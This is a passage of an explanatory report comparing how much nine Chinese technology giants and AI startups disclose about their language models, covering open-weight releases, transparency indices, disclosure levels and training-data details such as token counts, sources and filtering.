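# What Chinese technology giants and AI startups disclose in their model reports

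## Which companies and documents are being compared?

When a Chinese company releases a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, it usually publishes at least one document describing the model. Any such document counts as a model report, regardless of length. Training happens in private, so customers, researchers and regulators depend heavily on the developer's own account of what went into the model.

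This report compares nine developers. Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, Ant, Xiaomi and Meituan are technology giants, meaning companies whose main income does not come from selling language models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are startups founded to build AI models.

### The nine companies

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The last column gives the position in late 2026.

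| Company | Main business | Source of funds | Model family | Is the newest flagship open-weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | WeChat, games, cloud, advertising | Own revenue; Hong Kong listing | Hy (Hunyuan) | Yes: Hy4 |
| Baidu | Search advertising, AI cloud | Own revenue; Nasdaq and Hong Kong listings | ERNIE | Yes: ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview |
| ByteDance | TikTok, Douyin and other apps | Own revenue, largely advertising | Seed, Doubao | Unconfirmed |
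| Ant | Mobile payments and finance | Own revenue; Alibaba affiliate | Ling | Weights public for Ling-3.1-flash; flagship unconfirmed |
| Xiaomi | Phones, appliances, cars | Own revenue; Hong Kong listing | MiMo | Weights public for recent models; flagship unconfirmed |
| Meituan | Food delivery, local services | Own revenue; Hong Kong listing | LongCat | Unconfirmed for LongCat-2.0; its 2025 model was open |
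| DeepSeek | AI models | Hedge fund, then outside investors | DeepSeek V and R | Yes: V4.1-Flash; a larger V4.1-Pro is planned |
| Moonshot | AI models | Outside investors, including Alibaba | Kimi | Yes, with licence conditions: K3.1 Pro |
| MiniMax | AI models and consumer apps | Hong Kong listing | MiniMax-M | Weights public for M3; flagship unconfirmed |

The evidence for Ant, Xiaomi and MiniMax is indirect. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, searched the published weights of Chinese models for traces of the chips that generated their starting values. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, his November 2026 analysis included MiniMax-M3, Ling-3.1-flash and recent Xiaomi models. He needed downloadable weights for this, but these models were not necessarily the companies' flagships. The evidence for ByteDance is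 weaker still. In summer 2025 Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models, described ByteDance's research arm, Seed, as a source of varied models and widely read papers, but left open whether a flagship release would follow.

The distinction between giants and startups is also not always clear. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It closed its first external funding round only in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan (about US$7.4 billion), according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). A later round raised about 100 billion yuan. The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* cites unnamed sources who put Tencent among the biggest investors, so one of the giants has apparently invested in one of the startups.

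Alibaba, whose own Qwen models fall outside the comparison, has ties to both groups. Ant is an Alibaba affiliate, and Interconnects lists Alibaba as a lead investor in Moonshot. MiniMax began as a startup, but its shares already trade in Hong Kong, so it has public shareholders and the reporting duties of a listed company. Moonshot may soon be listed there too. The Geek's *Moonshot представила Kimi K3.1 Pro* cites a Bloomberg report of a valuation near $50 billion and a Hong Kong listing planned for early 2027.

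Baidu is a borderline case among the giants because Baidu (2026) attributed 53% of its general business revenue to AI in the third quarter of 2026. But that category includes cloud infrastructure and rented graphics processors, so the figure does not measure what Baidu earns from ERNIE, and Baidu remains classed as a giant.

### How a language model is made

A language model processes text as tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are billions of numbers that determine which token the model produces next. They start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely.

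Baidu used 33.5 trillion tokens in this stage for ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base, according to ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026). A total like this is about the least a company can disclose about its data. A fuller account would cover where the text came from, how much of it was computer code or Chinese, how engineers removed junk and duplicates, and whether they checked for contamination, meaning test questions or answers in the training data.

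After pretraining, a model can continue a text but follows instructions unreliably. Post-training covers the later stages that shape its behaviour and reasoning. Developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some also train it on another model's outputs, a method called distillation.

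Moonshot's two flagships of 2026 show how much a company can do at this stage. It built K3.1 Pro on top of K3, using reinforcement learning across hundreds of task areas. It also replaced some of the model's attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, with a version that handles long texts more efficiently. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology news report, reports that the model's estimated improvement over the average on Agent Arena, a ranking drawn from real users' sessions, rose from 0.9% to 5.1%. Both models have 2.8 trillion total parameters, so a report that covered only size and pretraining data would omit most of what separates them.

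Comparing model sizes takes care because most of these companies build mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. The total parameter count determines how much memory a model needs, while the active count largely determines how much calculation each token takes. Hy4 has 770 billion parameters in its language component and activates 49 billion per token, about 6%, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026). K3.1 Pro activates about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion, under 4%. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, of which DeepSeek (2026) lists 8 billion as active for input text and 16 billion for the text the model writes.

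That calculation is what people in the field call compute. They measure it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb for pretraining is:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base has 14 billion active parameters, so the rule gives 6 × 14 billion × 33.5 trillion, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is an estimate from the formula, not a figure from Baidu. It leaves out post-training, abandoned runs and small-scale experiments, which also cost money.

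A developer can also report GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors used multiplied by the hours each one ran. On a hypothetical chip that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, the same pretraining run would take about two million GPU-hours. A slower chip, or one that spends more time waiting for data, would need more. An outsider can estimate the FLOP from the active parameters and the token count, but needs the chip type and its working speed to estimate GPU-hours. Outsiders can't calculate what went wrong during training or how the company tested the model for dangerous behaviour. If the developer doesn't disclose these things, the public has to find out what it can by testing the model.

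### Technical report, model card and blog post

DeepSeek published all three kinds of document for V4.1-Flash in September 2026, so the model is a convenient example. The blog post is an announcement for customers and the press, with a few lines on the design, some benchmark charts, the prices and a timetable for retiring older models. The model card accompanies the files on Hugging Face, a website that hosts downloadable models. It gives the licence and the commands engineers need to run the model. Model cards typically also list specifications and scores.

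The technical report is the long document, 51 pages in this case, where readers would expect the company to explain how it built and tested the model. It looks like an academic paper, but companies usually publish technical reports without peer review, so no outside referee has asked for missing details or challenged weak comparisons.

A company's documents about the same model do not always contain the same claims. In the blog post announcing V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek justified phasing out V4-Pro, its much larger flagship, by citing tests from several parties that put V4.1-Flash ahead on performance, cost, speed and running time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch community's forum that compares the documents, points out that this claim also appears in the instructions for developers but not in the technical report, and that DeepSeek released no data to support it. It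 matters which document a claim comes from, because a company can put a strong claim in the document that requires the least evidence.

A company may announce a model before releasing its weights and safety documents. Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November 2026 as one of the world's leading open-source models. Exame's *Tencent lança Hy4* (2026) noted that the weights and the technical safety documents were still to come. Tencent released the weights on 20 November, with deployment instructions and what TechNode calls a safety evaluation card. For the sixteen days in between, the public had Tencent's self-reported scores (results that a developer measures and publishes itself) and could use the model through Tencent's services, but could not download it to examine it.

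### Open weights, open data and open code

Chinese companies and the press often call these models "open source", but most are more accurately described as open-weight. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) explains that many people argue true open-source AI requires sharing the training data and training code as well as the weights, which few developers do. An outsider with only the weights can run the model, adapt it and probe its behaviour, but would need the data and code to rebuild it or check what text it learned from.

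Open weights have practical and legal limits. The K3.1 Pro files take up about 5.6 terabytes at the usual precision, far too much for a home computer. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model's licence requires a company that sells access to it and has revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The licence also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. The MIT licence on V4.1-Flash and the Apache 2.0 licence on Hy4 are far more permissive.

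A company can release only part of its code. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, a technical report, and key infrastructure it had used for training. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports that DeepSeek published the inference code that serves V4.1-Flash to users on Huawei chips. This code helps other companies run the finished model cheaply, but it doesn't show how to train one. Neither article mentions a release of training data.

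Openness is therefore separate from disclosure depth, which is how specific and checkable a report is on a given item. A company can release all of a model's parameters with a two-page model card, or describe its methods at length without releasing the model.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to Hy4

The current run of releases began with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025. DeepSeek published technical reports for both. It restricted large-scale commercial use of V3 but released R1 under the MIT licence. R1's release triggered a fall in American technology shares. Other companies changed their release policies in the following months. Moonshot, for example, had kept its early K1 and K1.5 models closed but began releasing weights after R1.

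Baidu changed course most sharply. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had been one of China's most prominent advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company released the weights of ERNIE 4.5. That summer the newsletter Interconnects ranked 19 Chinese developers by their contributions to open AI. Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi were in the lower tiers, and Xiaomi had so far released only small models. Tencent placed higher, though the newsletter considered its licences unusually strict. Meituan was not on the list, but by early December its LongCat-Flash-Chat was level with several DeepSeek and Alibaba models in a ranking reproduced by Meinhardt and colleagues. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likened the arrival of such companies to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash building language models from scratch.

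The models grew much larger in 2026. DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, with a Pro version of 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot released the weights of K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July. On 10 September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash and announced that requests for V4-Pro would go to this smaller model until V4.1-Pro was ready. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on its paid service on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November, the same day Tencent announced Hy4. Hy4 is more than two and a half times the size of Tencent's previous generation, Hy3, which had 295 billion parameters according to The News' *Tencent's new Hy4 AI model Is 2.6 times bigger than Hy3*. The Apache licence was also a marked change from the 2025 terms.

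Baidu published ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base on 6 November. "Base" is the usual label for a model before most of its post-training. On 24 November, Baidu published the weights of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, the version it had shown customers earlier that month, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

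## How deep do the reports go, and how can depth be measured?

Three public indices score the openness of AI models and their developers, but none is enough to rank the nine companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only one of them, DeepSeek. The Artificial Analysis Openness Index covers newer models, but much of its score depends on whether people can freely use a model, not on what the developer discloses. The European Open Source AI Index covers seven of the companies, but mostly through models they have since replaced.

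### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

All the language models compared here are foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies that develop such models against 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and human labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its design, abilities and risks. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules of use.

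Many indicators require precise information. For public datasets, for example, a developer has to name the five largest sources it used. Compute has nine indicators: the amount used in the final training run, the total including experiments, the duration, the hardware, the hardware's provider, the energy use, the carbon emissions, the water use, and the division of computing power among teams. Each indicator is worth one point, including the one for releasing the weights, so a company loses as much for leaving out its water use as for leaving out its training compute.

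Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek a score of 32 out of 100 and Alibaba, the only other Chinese company in the index, 26. The average was 41, and IBM had the highest score, 95. Developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than developers of closed ones, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta all finished in the bottom half.

The score of 32 is for DeepSeek as a company and is a weaker measure of its technical reports. The post-release indicators cover government contracts, whistleblower protection and enforcement statistics, which few developers would put in a paper about training a model, so a company could describe its training thoroughly and still score badly.

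The comparison with IBM also depends on how the graders gathered their evidence. Seven companies, including IBM, submitted their own accounts. DeepSeek did not, so Wan and colleagues searched its public documents themselves and used an AI agent to catch what they had missed. Companies that prepared their own accounts scored considerably higher, partly because the process gives them a chance to publish more. In the 2024 edition, companies used their submissions to release new information on 16.6 indicators on average. DeepSeek's score therefore reflects only what outsiders could find, without the additions IBM was able to make in its submission.

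A developer's score can also depend on which model is graded. Stanford CRFM (2025) lists R1 as the DeepSeek model in the index. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3-Base and published a separate technical report for V3. One indicator covers the amount of compute used in "the model's final training run". For R1, that could mean only the later reasoning training, or it could include the pretraining of V3-Base. A grader who took the narrower reading would give R1 no credit for compute figures in the V3 report. The same problem would arise with Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, which extends K3.

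### The Artificial Analysis Openness Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, launched its own index in December 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that the usual labels "open" and "closed" depend almost entirely on whether people can download the weights, and barely reflect licences, data or methods. Its index awards up to three points for each of six components, and the company rescales the total, out of 18, to a score out of 100.

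Two of the components, access to the weights and the licence on them, measure availability. The other four measure transparency: how much training data the developer discloses or shares, the licence on that data, how fully the developer describes its methods, and whether it releases its training code. Artificial Analysis grades pretraining and post-training data separately and averages the two grades.

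Artificial Analysis's specification includes example models for most of the steps, so some scores can be reconstructed. The table shows reconstructed scores for Olmo 3, from the American nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, and for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2. The DeepSeek-V3.2 column is incomplete because the specification does not place that model on every component.

| Component (0 to 3 points) | Olmo 3 | Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
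|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Licence on weights | 3 | 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Data disclosed or shared | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Licence on data | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Description of methods | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training code and tools | 3 | 1 | 0 to 3 |
| Total out of 18 | 16 | 12 | 5 to 11 |
| Rescaled to 100 | 89 | 67 | 28 to 61 |

Olmo 3 gets all six points for availability, because anyone can download it and its licence has no meaningful restrictions. The Allen Institute released all of its pretraining and post-training data, which earns three points at each stage. The data licence earns only one point because it requires users to credit the source. Full marks for methods and code bring the total to 16 out of 18, or 89 on the final scale. Nemotron scores four points lower. It loses one for the licence on its weights, one because Nvidia shared only part of its data, and two because Nvidia named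 its training tools without publishing a complete training pipeline.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scores zero for data at both stages. Artificial Analysis gives a zero when a developer discloses nothing or describes its data only in general terms, without specific sources. DeepSeek gets two points on methods for what the specification calls "limited general technical disclosure". Only V3.2's licence and training code remain uncertain. If V3.2 had the MIT licence that DeepSeek used for R1 and V4.1-Flash, its score would be at least 44.

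About a third of the points depend on access and licensing, so an open-weight model under a permissive licence scores at least 33 even if its developer publishes nothing about how it trained the model. A new licence can also change a score when disclosure stays the same. MiniMax released M2 under the MIT licence, but Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) describes the licence on the later M2.7 as commercially restricted. That restriction would lower M2.7's score even if MiniMax had documented both models equally well. Kimi K2 gets only one of three points for its licence because Moonshot required attribution.

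Updates also complicate scoring. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* gives a new version credit only for disclosures explicitly about that version, although developers can state which parts have stayed the same. This probably explains why Zhipu, a Chinese startup outside this comparison, received three points for its description of GLM-4.5's methods but one point for its successor, GLM-4.6. The rule makes sense, since an old report may not describe a new model accurately. But a company that releases frequent updates has to keep writing reports, or at least confirming what has not changed, to maintain its score.

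None of the nine companies appears in the top 15 entries on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The first 14 entries, from the Allen Institute, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models, all score 89, and the fifteenth, an Nvidia model, scores 83. A developer has to release a substantial part of its training data to score that high, because a model that earns no points for data can get at most 12 of the 18 points, which is a score of 67.

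### The European Open Source AI Index

The European Open Source AI Index, which the Dutch Research Council supports, rates models on each criterion separately and often gives a short reason for the rating. Readers can see which item is missing without inferring it from a total score.

The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), for example, assesses a Moonshot model from January 2026. The index's reviewers found weights for the finished model but not for the base model. Moonshot's code repository contained no training code, so they had no code documentation to assess. They judged the hardware description sufficient. Moonshot had also published a model card and a preprint, a paper put online without waiting for peer review. The fields for training data, a peer-reviewed paper and a datasheet are blank. A datasheet is a structured description of a dataset, including where it came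 from and how it was collected.

The European Open Source AI Index also defines a model card more strictly than many companies do. It requires a standardised document with comprehensive information on the model's architecture, training, fine-tuning and evaluation. Many documents that companies call model cards give the architecture and scores but include almost nothing about training.

Written reasons can also distinguish a weak disclosure from none. The European Open Source AI Index's *MiMo* entry, which covers Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, cites a preprint in which Xiaomi described the data. The entry adds that the description is only high-level for both the base model and the finished one. Under the Artificial Analysis rules, a description without specific sources could score zero, the same as no disclosure.

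The indices' main weakness for comparing these nine companies is their limited coverage. The table shows the models from the two indices whose entries are easiest to compare, along with a more recent release from each company.

| Company | Transparency Index (2025) | European index (August 2026) | More recent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Not graded | Hunyuan-7B | Hy4 |
| Baidu | Not graded | No entry | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview |
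| ByteDance | Not graded | Seed-OSS-36B | Unconfirmed |
| Ant | Not graded | Ling-2.5-1T | Ling-3.1-flash |
| Xiaomi | Not graded | MiMo-V2-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Meituan | Not graded | No entry | LongCat-2.0 |
| DeepSeek | R1: 32 out of 100 | R1 and V3.2 | V4.1-Flash |
| Moonshot | Not graded | Kimi K2.5 | K3.1 Pro |
| MiniMax | Not graded | MiniMax-M2.5 | M3 |

Tencent has the most clearly outdated entry in the European Open Source AI Index. The index's *Hunyuan* page rates a 7-billion-parameter model from July 2025, less than a hundredth the size of Tencent's current flagship, Hy4. What Tencent disclosed about the older model is weak evidence of what it discloses about Hy4. Artificial Analysis is more current. Its Japanese-language comparison of open-weight models, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, includes Hy4, K3.1 Pro, V4.1-Flash, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Ling 3.1 Flash.

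A missing entry doesn't necessarily mean a company has disclosed nothing. *The Chinese-Western divide in AI* (Blankvoort, 2025), a guide for the European index, noted that some Chinese developers publish on domestic platforms such as ModelScope and WiseModel, where Western researchers can easily overlook lesser-known models. Blankvoort also wrote in August 2025 that Baidu had contributed no models that fit the index, although Baidu had released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 in June. He did not explain how he applied the criteria to ERNIE.

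### Four levels of disclosure

None of the indices has a separate item for failures during training, and only the Transparency Index covers safety testing. A single total would also hide differences between topics, because a developer can describe a model's design precisely but say nothing about its risks.

Rating each item on a four-step scale avoids both problems. The examples in the table all come from *Hy4 preview*, Tencent's model card for the early version of Hy4.

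| Step | What the developer provides | Example from the Hy4 preview card |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Nothing about the item | Safety test results |
| Vague | A general statement, with no figure, name or procedure to pin it down | A "substantially larger" post-training run |
| Specific | A figure, name or procedure definite enough to turn out wrong | A comparison by 163 experts on 203 tasks |
| Checkable | A specific claim, with enough public material for an outsider to test or repeat it | 770 billion parameters |

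A statement is specific, rather than vague, if new evidence could show that it is false. Tencent wrote that it had scaled up its training data and built some of it around the work of its own engineers, game developers and analysts. Readers can infer something about Tencent's priorities from this, but the model card gives no token count and names no datasets, so almost any quantity or mixture of data would be consistent with it.

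The expert comparison is much more definite. Tencent had 163 of its own experts rate models' answers without knowing which model had produced them. Hy4 preview won 46.8% of the 203 tasks against Zhipu's GLM 5.3, tied 12.8% and lost 40.4%. Tencent concluded that its model was slightly ahead. Because it published the percentages and the number of tasks, a reader can calculate that Hy4 preview had 95 wins, 26 ties and 82 losses.

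If the two models were equally good and each of the 177 decided tasks were a coin toss, a gap this large in either direction would appear about a third of the time. The result against Kimi K3, with 104 wins and 83 losses, is somewhat stronger, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. Treating the tasks as independent coin tosses is a simplification, but the results are still only weak evidence that Hy4 preview was better than either rival. The comparison is specific but not checkable, because the card doesn't include the tasks or the experts' individual ratings.

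Readers can check the parameter count because Tencent released the weights. The card lists 770 billion parameters in the main model and another 10 billion in an extra layer that speeds up text generation. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, 780 billion parameters take up 1.56 terabytes. The software developer Simon Willison reported the same download size on the day of the release (*Introducing Hy4 Preview*, 2026). Anyone with enough storage can also count the layers and experts directly.

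Claims about the training process are much harder to make checkable. An outsider can't count the tokens in a private dataset or read a data centre's electricity meter months after training. But the developer can publish related figures, such as the chip type and the number of GPU-hours and tokens, so that others can test whether they are consistent. For some items, consistency is all an outsider can establish without access to the company's records.

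The steps also describe how much a reader could learn from a claim, not whether it is true, so a precise figure can be wrong and a vague statement can be honest. But a false statement is easier to expose when it is specific, and easier still when other people can repeat the measurement.

### How the documents have changed

DeepSeek has kept the most consistent format, with technical reports for V3, R1 and V4.1-Flash. Moonshot has also continued to publish papers on its major models, with a preprint for K2.5 and a technical report for K3. Moonshot published the K3 report before it released the upgraded K3.1 Pro, so readers can use the report for what the two models share, but not for the later reinforcement learning.

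According to *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, MiniMax released M2's weights for commercial use but published no technical report and did not disclose the model's training data or specific training methods. Such gaps can persist in later versions. Anyone could download M2.5, but the European Open Source AI Index lists its base as "MiniMax-Text-01?", with a question mark, apparently because the people cataloguing it were unsure which earlier model MiniMax had started from.

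M3's scores also came out before its weights. Artificial Analysis published its test results on 8 June 2026, when MiniMax was still promising to release the weights in about ten days. Because Artificial Analysis is an independent tester, its results were better evidence than MiniMax's own scores would have been, but they revealed nothing about how MiniMax had built the model.

Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has a preprint. In its later notice for the MiMo-V2.5 series, Xiaomi directed readers to its blog for details and said it had released the weights of two models, including their base versions, under the MIT licence. Researchers can compare the base weights with the finished model to see what post-training changed.

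Tencent relied heavily on a model card for Hy4 preview, which it released on 29 August 2026, more than two months before it announced the full Hy4. The card describes the model's architecture in detail, including the number of layers, the size of each expert, the number of attention heads and more than a dozen other specifications. Tencent also acknowledges in the card that the model can spend too long reasoning about complex tasks and tends to check its own work excessively. But the card contains no compute figure or safety results, and it describes training in only a few sentences.

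The card's Hugging Face page links to two papers, but neither is about how Tencent trained Hy4. One is about IndexCache, a technique for reusing calculations across layers. The other is DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2. Tencent adapted an attention method from that model, so an engineer who wants to understand this part of Hy4 has to read a competitor's report. By the time Tencent released the weights of the full version in November, it had added a separate safety evaluation card, so the August document alone doesn't show everything the company eventually published.

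Checking individual items measures a report's depth better than counting its pages. For example, Tencent's short model card compares its new model with others and gives the number of experts and tasks, the average ratings, and the shares of wins, ties and losses. DeepSeek published a 51-page technical report alongside its blog post, but gave no data for the post's claim that V4.1-Flash had beaten V4-Pro.

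## What do they say about training data?

A developer can disclose five things about its training data: the number of tokens, the sources of the text, the mixture (how much of each kind was used), the filtering, and the amount of synthetic data (text written by a model). Most developers of open-weight models disclose the number of tokens and little else.

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) assessed 27 open-weight releases from several countries against 24 of the Transparency Index's indicators, applied only to pretraining. Twenty-three releases met the indicator for data size, five met the one for how the developer acquired its data, two met the one for languages, and none met the one for domains (the proportions of different subject matter). An AI model drafted the scores, and both authors checked them against the documents.

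Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, found a similar gap in a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only one report disclosed all three of data mixture, token count and compute. Two AI models read each report independently, and a script checked that the passages they quoted appeared in it.

Both studies are mainly evidence about the field as a whole. Of the nine companies here, Islam and Zaman covered only DeepSeek.

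### How many tokens?

The table gives the pretraining figures for each company. "Not stated" means the named document contains no figure. "Unconfirmed" means the company may have published one.

| Company | Model | Pretraining tokens | Other information about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April 2026) | 32 trillion and 33 trillion | Kinds of text, without shares; the purpose of one filter |
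| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (2025) | 15.5 trillion | Four broad domains, without shares; a method for rewriting text |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | About 15 trillion on top of K2's | Types of text, image and video used at each stage |
| Tencent | Hy3 preview (April 2026) | Not stated in the model card | None in the model card |
| Tencent | Hy4 preview (August 2026) | Not stated in the model card | A general statement that the data had grown |
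| Baidu | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base (November 2026) | 33.5 trillion | Unconfirmed |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Flash (December 2025) | Unconfirmed | A high-level description |
| MiniMax | M2 (2025) | Unconfirmed | Training data undisclosed at release |
| ByteDance, Ant, Meituan | Current models | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

Token counts are only fully comparable between models that share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, and that of Tencent's Hy3 preview has 120,832. Two tokenizers can cut the same Chinese sentence or line of code into different numbers of tokens, so DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens and Baidu's 33.5 trillion may represent quite different amounts of text.

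A token count can also leave out earlier training. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and visual data. But Moonshot built K2.5 on K2, which had already trained on 15.5 trillion tokens of text. The report also lists a later stage for long documents and videos, with 500 billion and then 200 billion tokens. Across these stages, the language model processed roughly 31 trillion tokens, about twice the main figure in the report. Moonshot used another trillion tokens to train the component that converts images into a form the language model can use.

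When Moonshot launched K3, the next major version, it did not disclose even the basic figures. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, listed the training datasets and methods as undisclosed. Moonshot claimed that K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, and credited this to a new architecture and to improved training and "data recipes". It did not describe the recipes, so nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from the data. Moonshot later published a technical report, but whether it contains a token count is unconfirmed.

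### Sources and mixture

The Transparency Index distinguishes several ways a developer can acquire data: taking existing public datasets, crawling the web, using data from its own products, licensing data from others, having people create or annotate it, or generating it with a model. A developer can list the kinds of text in its corpus without disclosing how it acquired them.

In the technical report on V4, for example, DeepSeek (2026) wrote that the corpus contains mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and other high-quality categories, and that its multilingual collection is larger than before. DeepSeek also wrote that it gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports when it selected long documents. This describes the kinds of text but not their sources. The papers could have come from an open archive, from a publisher under licence or from an unauthorised library, and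 the legal consequences would differ in each case.

Data from their own products is especially important for the technology giants, because their services have enormous numbers of users. On the model card for the final version of Hy3, Tencent wrote that it had gathered feedback from more than 50 products after the preview and scaled up post-training with "higher quality data". This could mean that users' conversations became training examples, or only that product teams told the researchers what was going wrong. The difference matters a good deal to users, but the wording fits both.

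The earlier card for the Hy3 preview has no information about training data. Its "Training" section is for users who want to adapt the finished model. Tencent did publish a comparison of its base model with three competitors on 20 benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the base model scored 76.28, against 71.20 for Kimi K2 and 59.37 for DeepSeek-V3, even though it has fewer active parameters than either. Tencent might have used more mathematical text, filtered it better or generated additional problems. Contamination could also have raised the score. Readers can't tell from the card which of these explains the result.

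Moonshot said more about K2, but not enough to reconstruct the mixture. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) divides the corpus into web text, code, mathematics and knowledge without giving the share of each. Code could have made up 20% of the 15.5 trillion training tokens (3.1 trillion) or 40% (6.2 trillion), which would be very different training runs.

Fuller disclosure is possible. Islam and Zaman point out that Meta's 2023 report on its first Llama model named the data sources and gave the sampling proportion for each. Meta's later Llama reports had no equivalent breakdown.

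Moonshot came closer to this for one part of the K2.5 mixture, the balance of visual and text tokens. Developers often add images late in training and in large quantities. Moonshot tested this against two alternatives while keeping the total numbers of visual and text tokens fixed:

| When visual data started | Visual share from then on | Visual reasoning score | Text knowledge score | Code score |
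|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the beginning | 10% | 43.8 | 45.5 | 24.8 |
| Halfway through | 20% | 40.7 | 43.9 | 24.0 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 39.0 | 43.1 | 24.0 |

In all three cases, visual tokens make up 10% of the whole run (50% of the last fifth, for example, is 10% of the total), so the experiment tested when to introduce the images. An early start gave the best results on these three measures. Other developers can use this finding without access to Moonshot's data. The 10% figure applies only to the experiment, and the finding doesn't reveal the proportion in the actual model. Moonshot wrote that it had kept that ratio constant throughout training and called it "moderate".

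### Filtering and inherited descriptions

The way developers clean raw web text affects what the model learns. Islam and Zaman use separate indicators for the purpose, methods and techniques of this processing. Fewer open-weight releases met the more detailed indicators, with 14 meeting the one for purpose, ten the one for methods and six the one for techniques.

DeepSeek says it filtered batches of auto-generated and templated web content out of V4's training data to reduce the risk of model collapse, a loss of quality and variety that can occur when models learn from text produced by other models. But the report's section on data construction doesn't explain how the filter recognised such text or how much it removed.

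Much of the remaining description depends on older documents. DeepSeek started from the V3 corpus and wrote that it "largely" followed V3's pre-processing. It listed some differences, including a few new special tokens and a change that stops the model from relating unconnected documents in the same training sequence. Moonshot wrote that most of K2's data pipelines followed the methods in its K1.5 report. Readers can check the older reports, but "largely" and "most" leave it unclear which parts still apply.

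Like Artificial Analysis, Islam and Zaman gave credit for an older description only if the developer had stated that it still applied. Under this rule, DeepSeek's score fell over successive releases:

| DeepSeek release | Pretraining disclosure score out of 24 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM | 6 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 6 |
| V2 | 6 |
| V3 Base | 5 |
| V3.2 Base | 4 |
| V4-Flash | 3 |

The average for the open-weight releases was 5.19, so DeepSeek went from slightly above average to clearly below it. Some of the decline may reflect missing statements about what had stayed the same, and it doesn't show that DeepSeek withdrew anything. Nor was the decline unusual, since scores fell in 11 of the study's 24 comparisons between neighbouring releases and rose in only six. Still, readers have less applicable information about what went into V4 than readers of the V2 report had about V2, at least on these 24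 items.

### How Moonshot rewrote its training text

Moonshot describes the synthetic text in K2's pretraining data in more detail than the rest. High-quality text is scarce, and a model doesn't learn all the facts in a document from one pass. Repeating the document helps less each time, and the model may start to memorise the wording. Moonshot therefore used a language model to write new versions of the same material.

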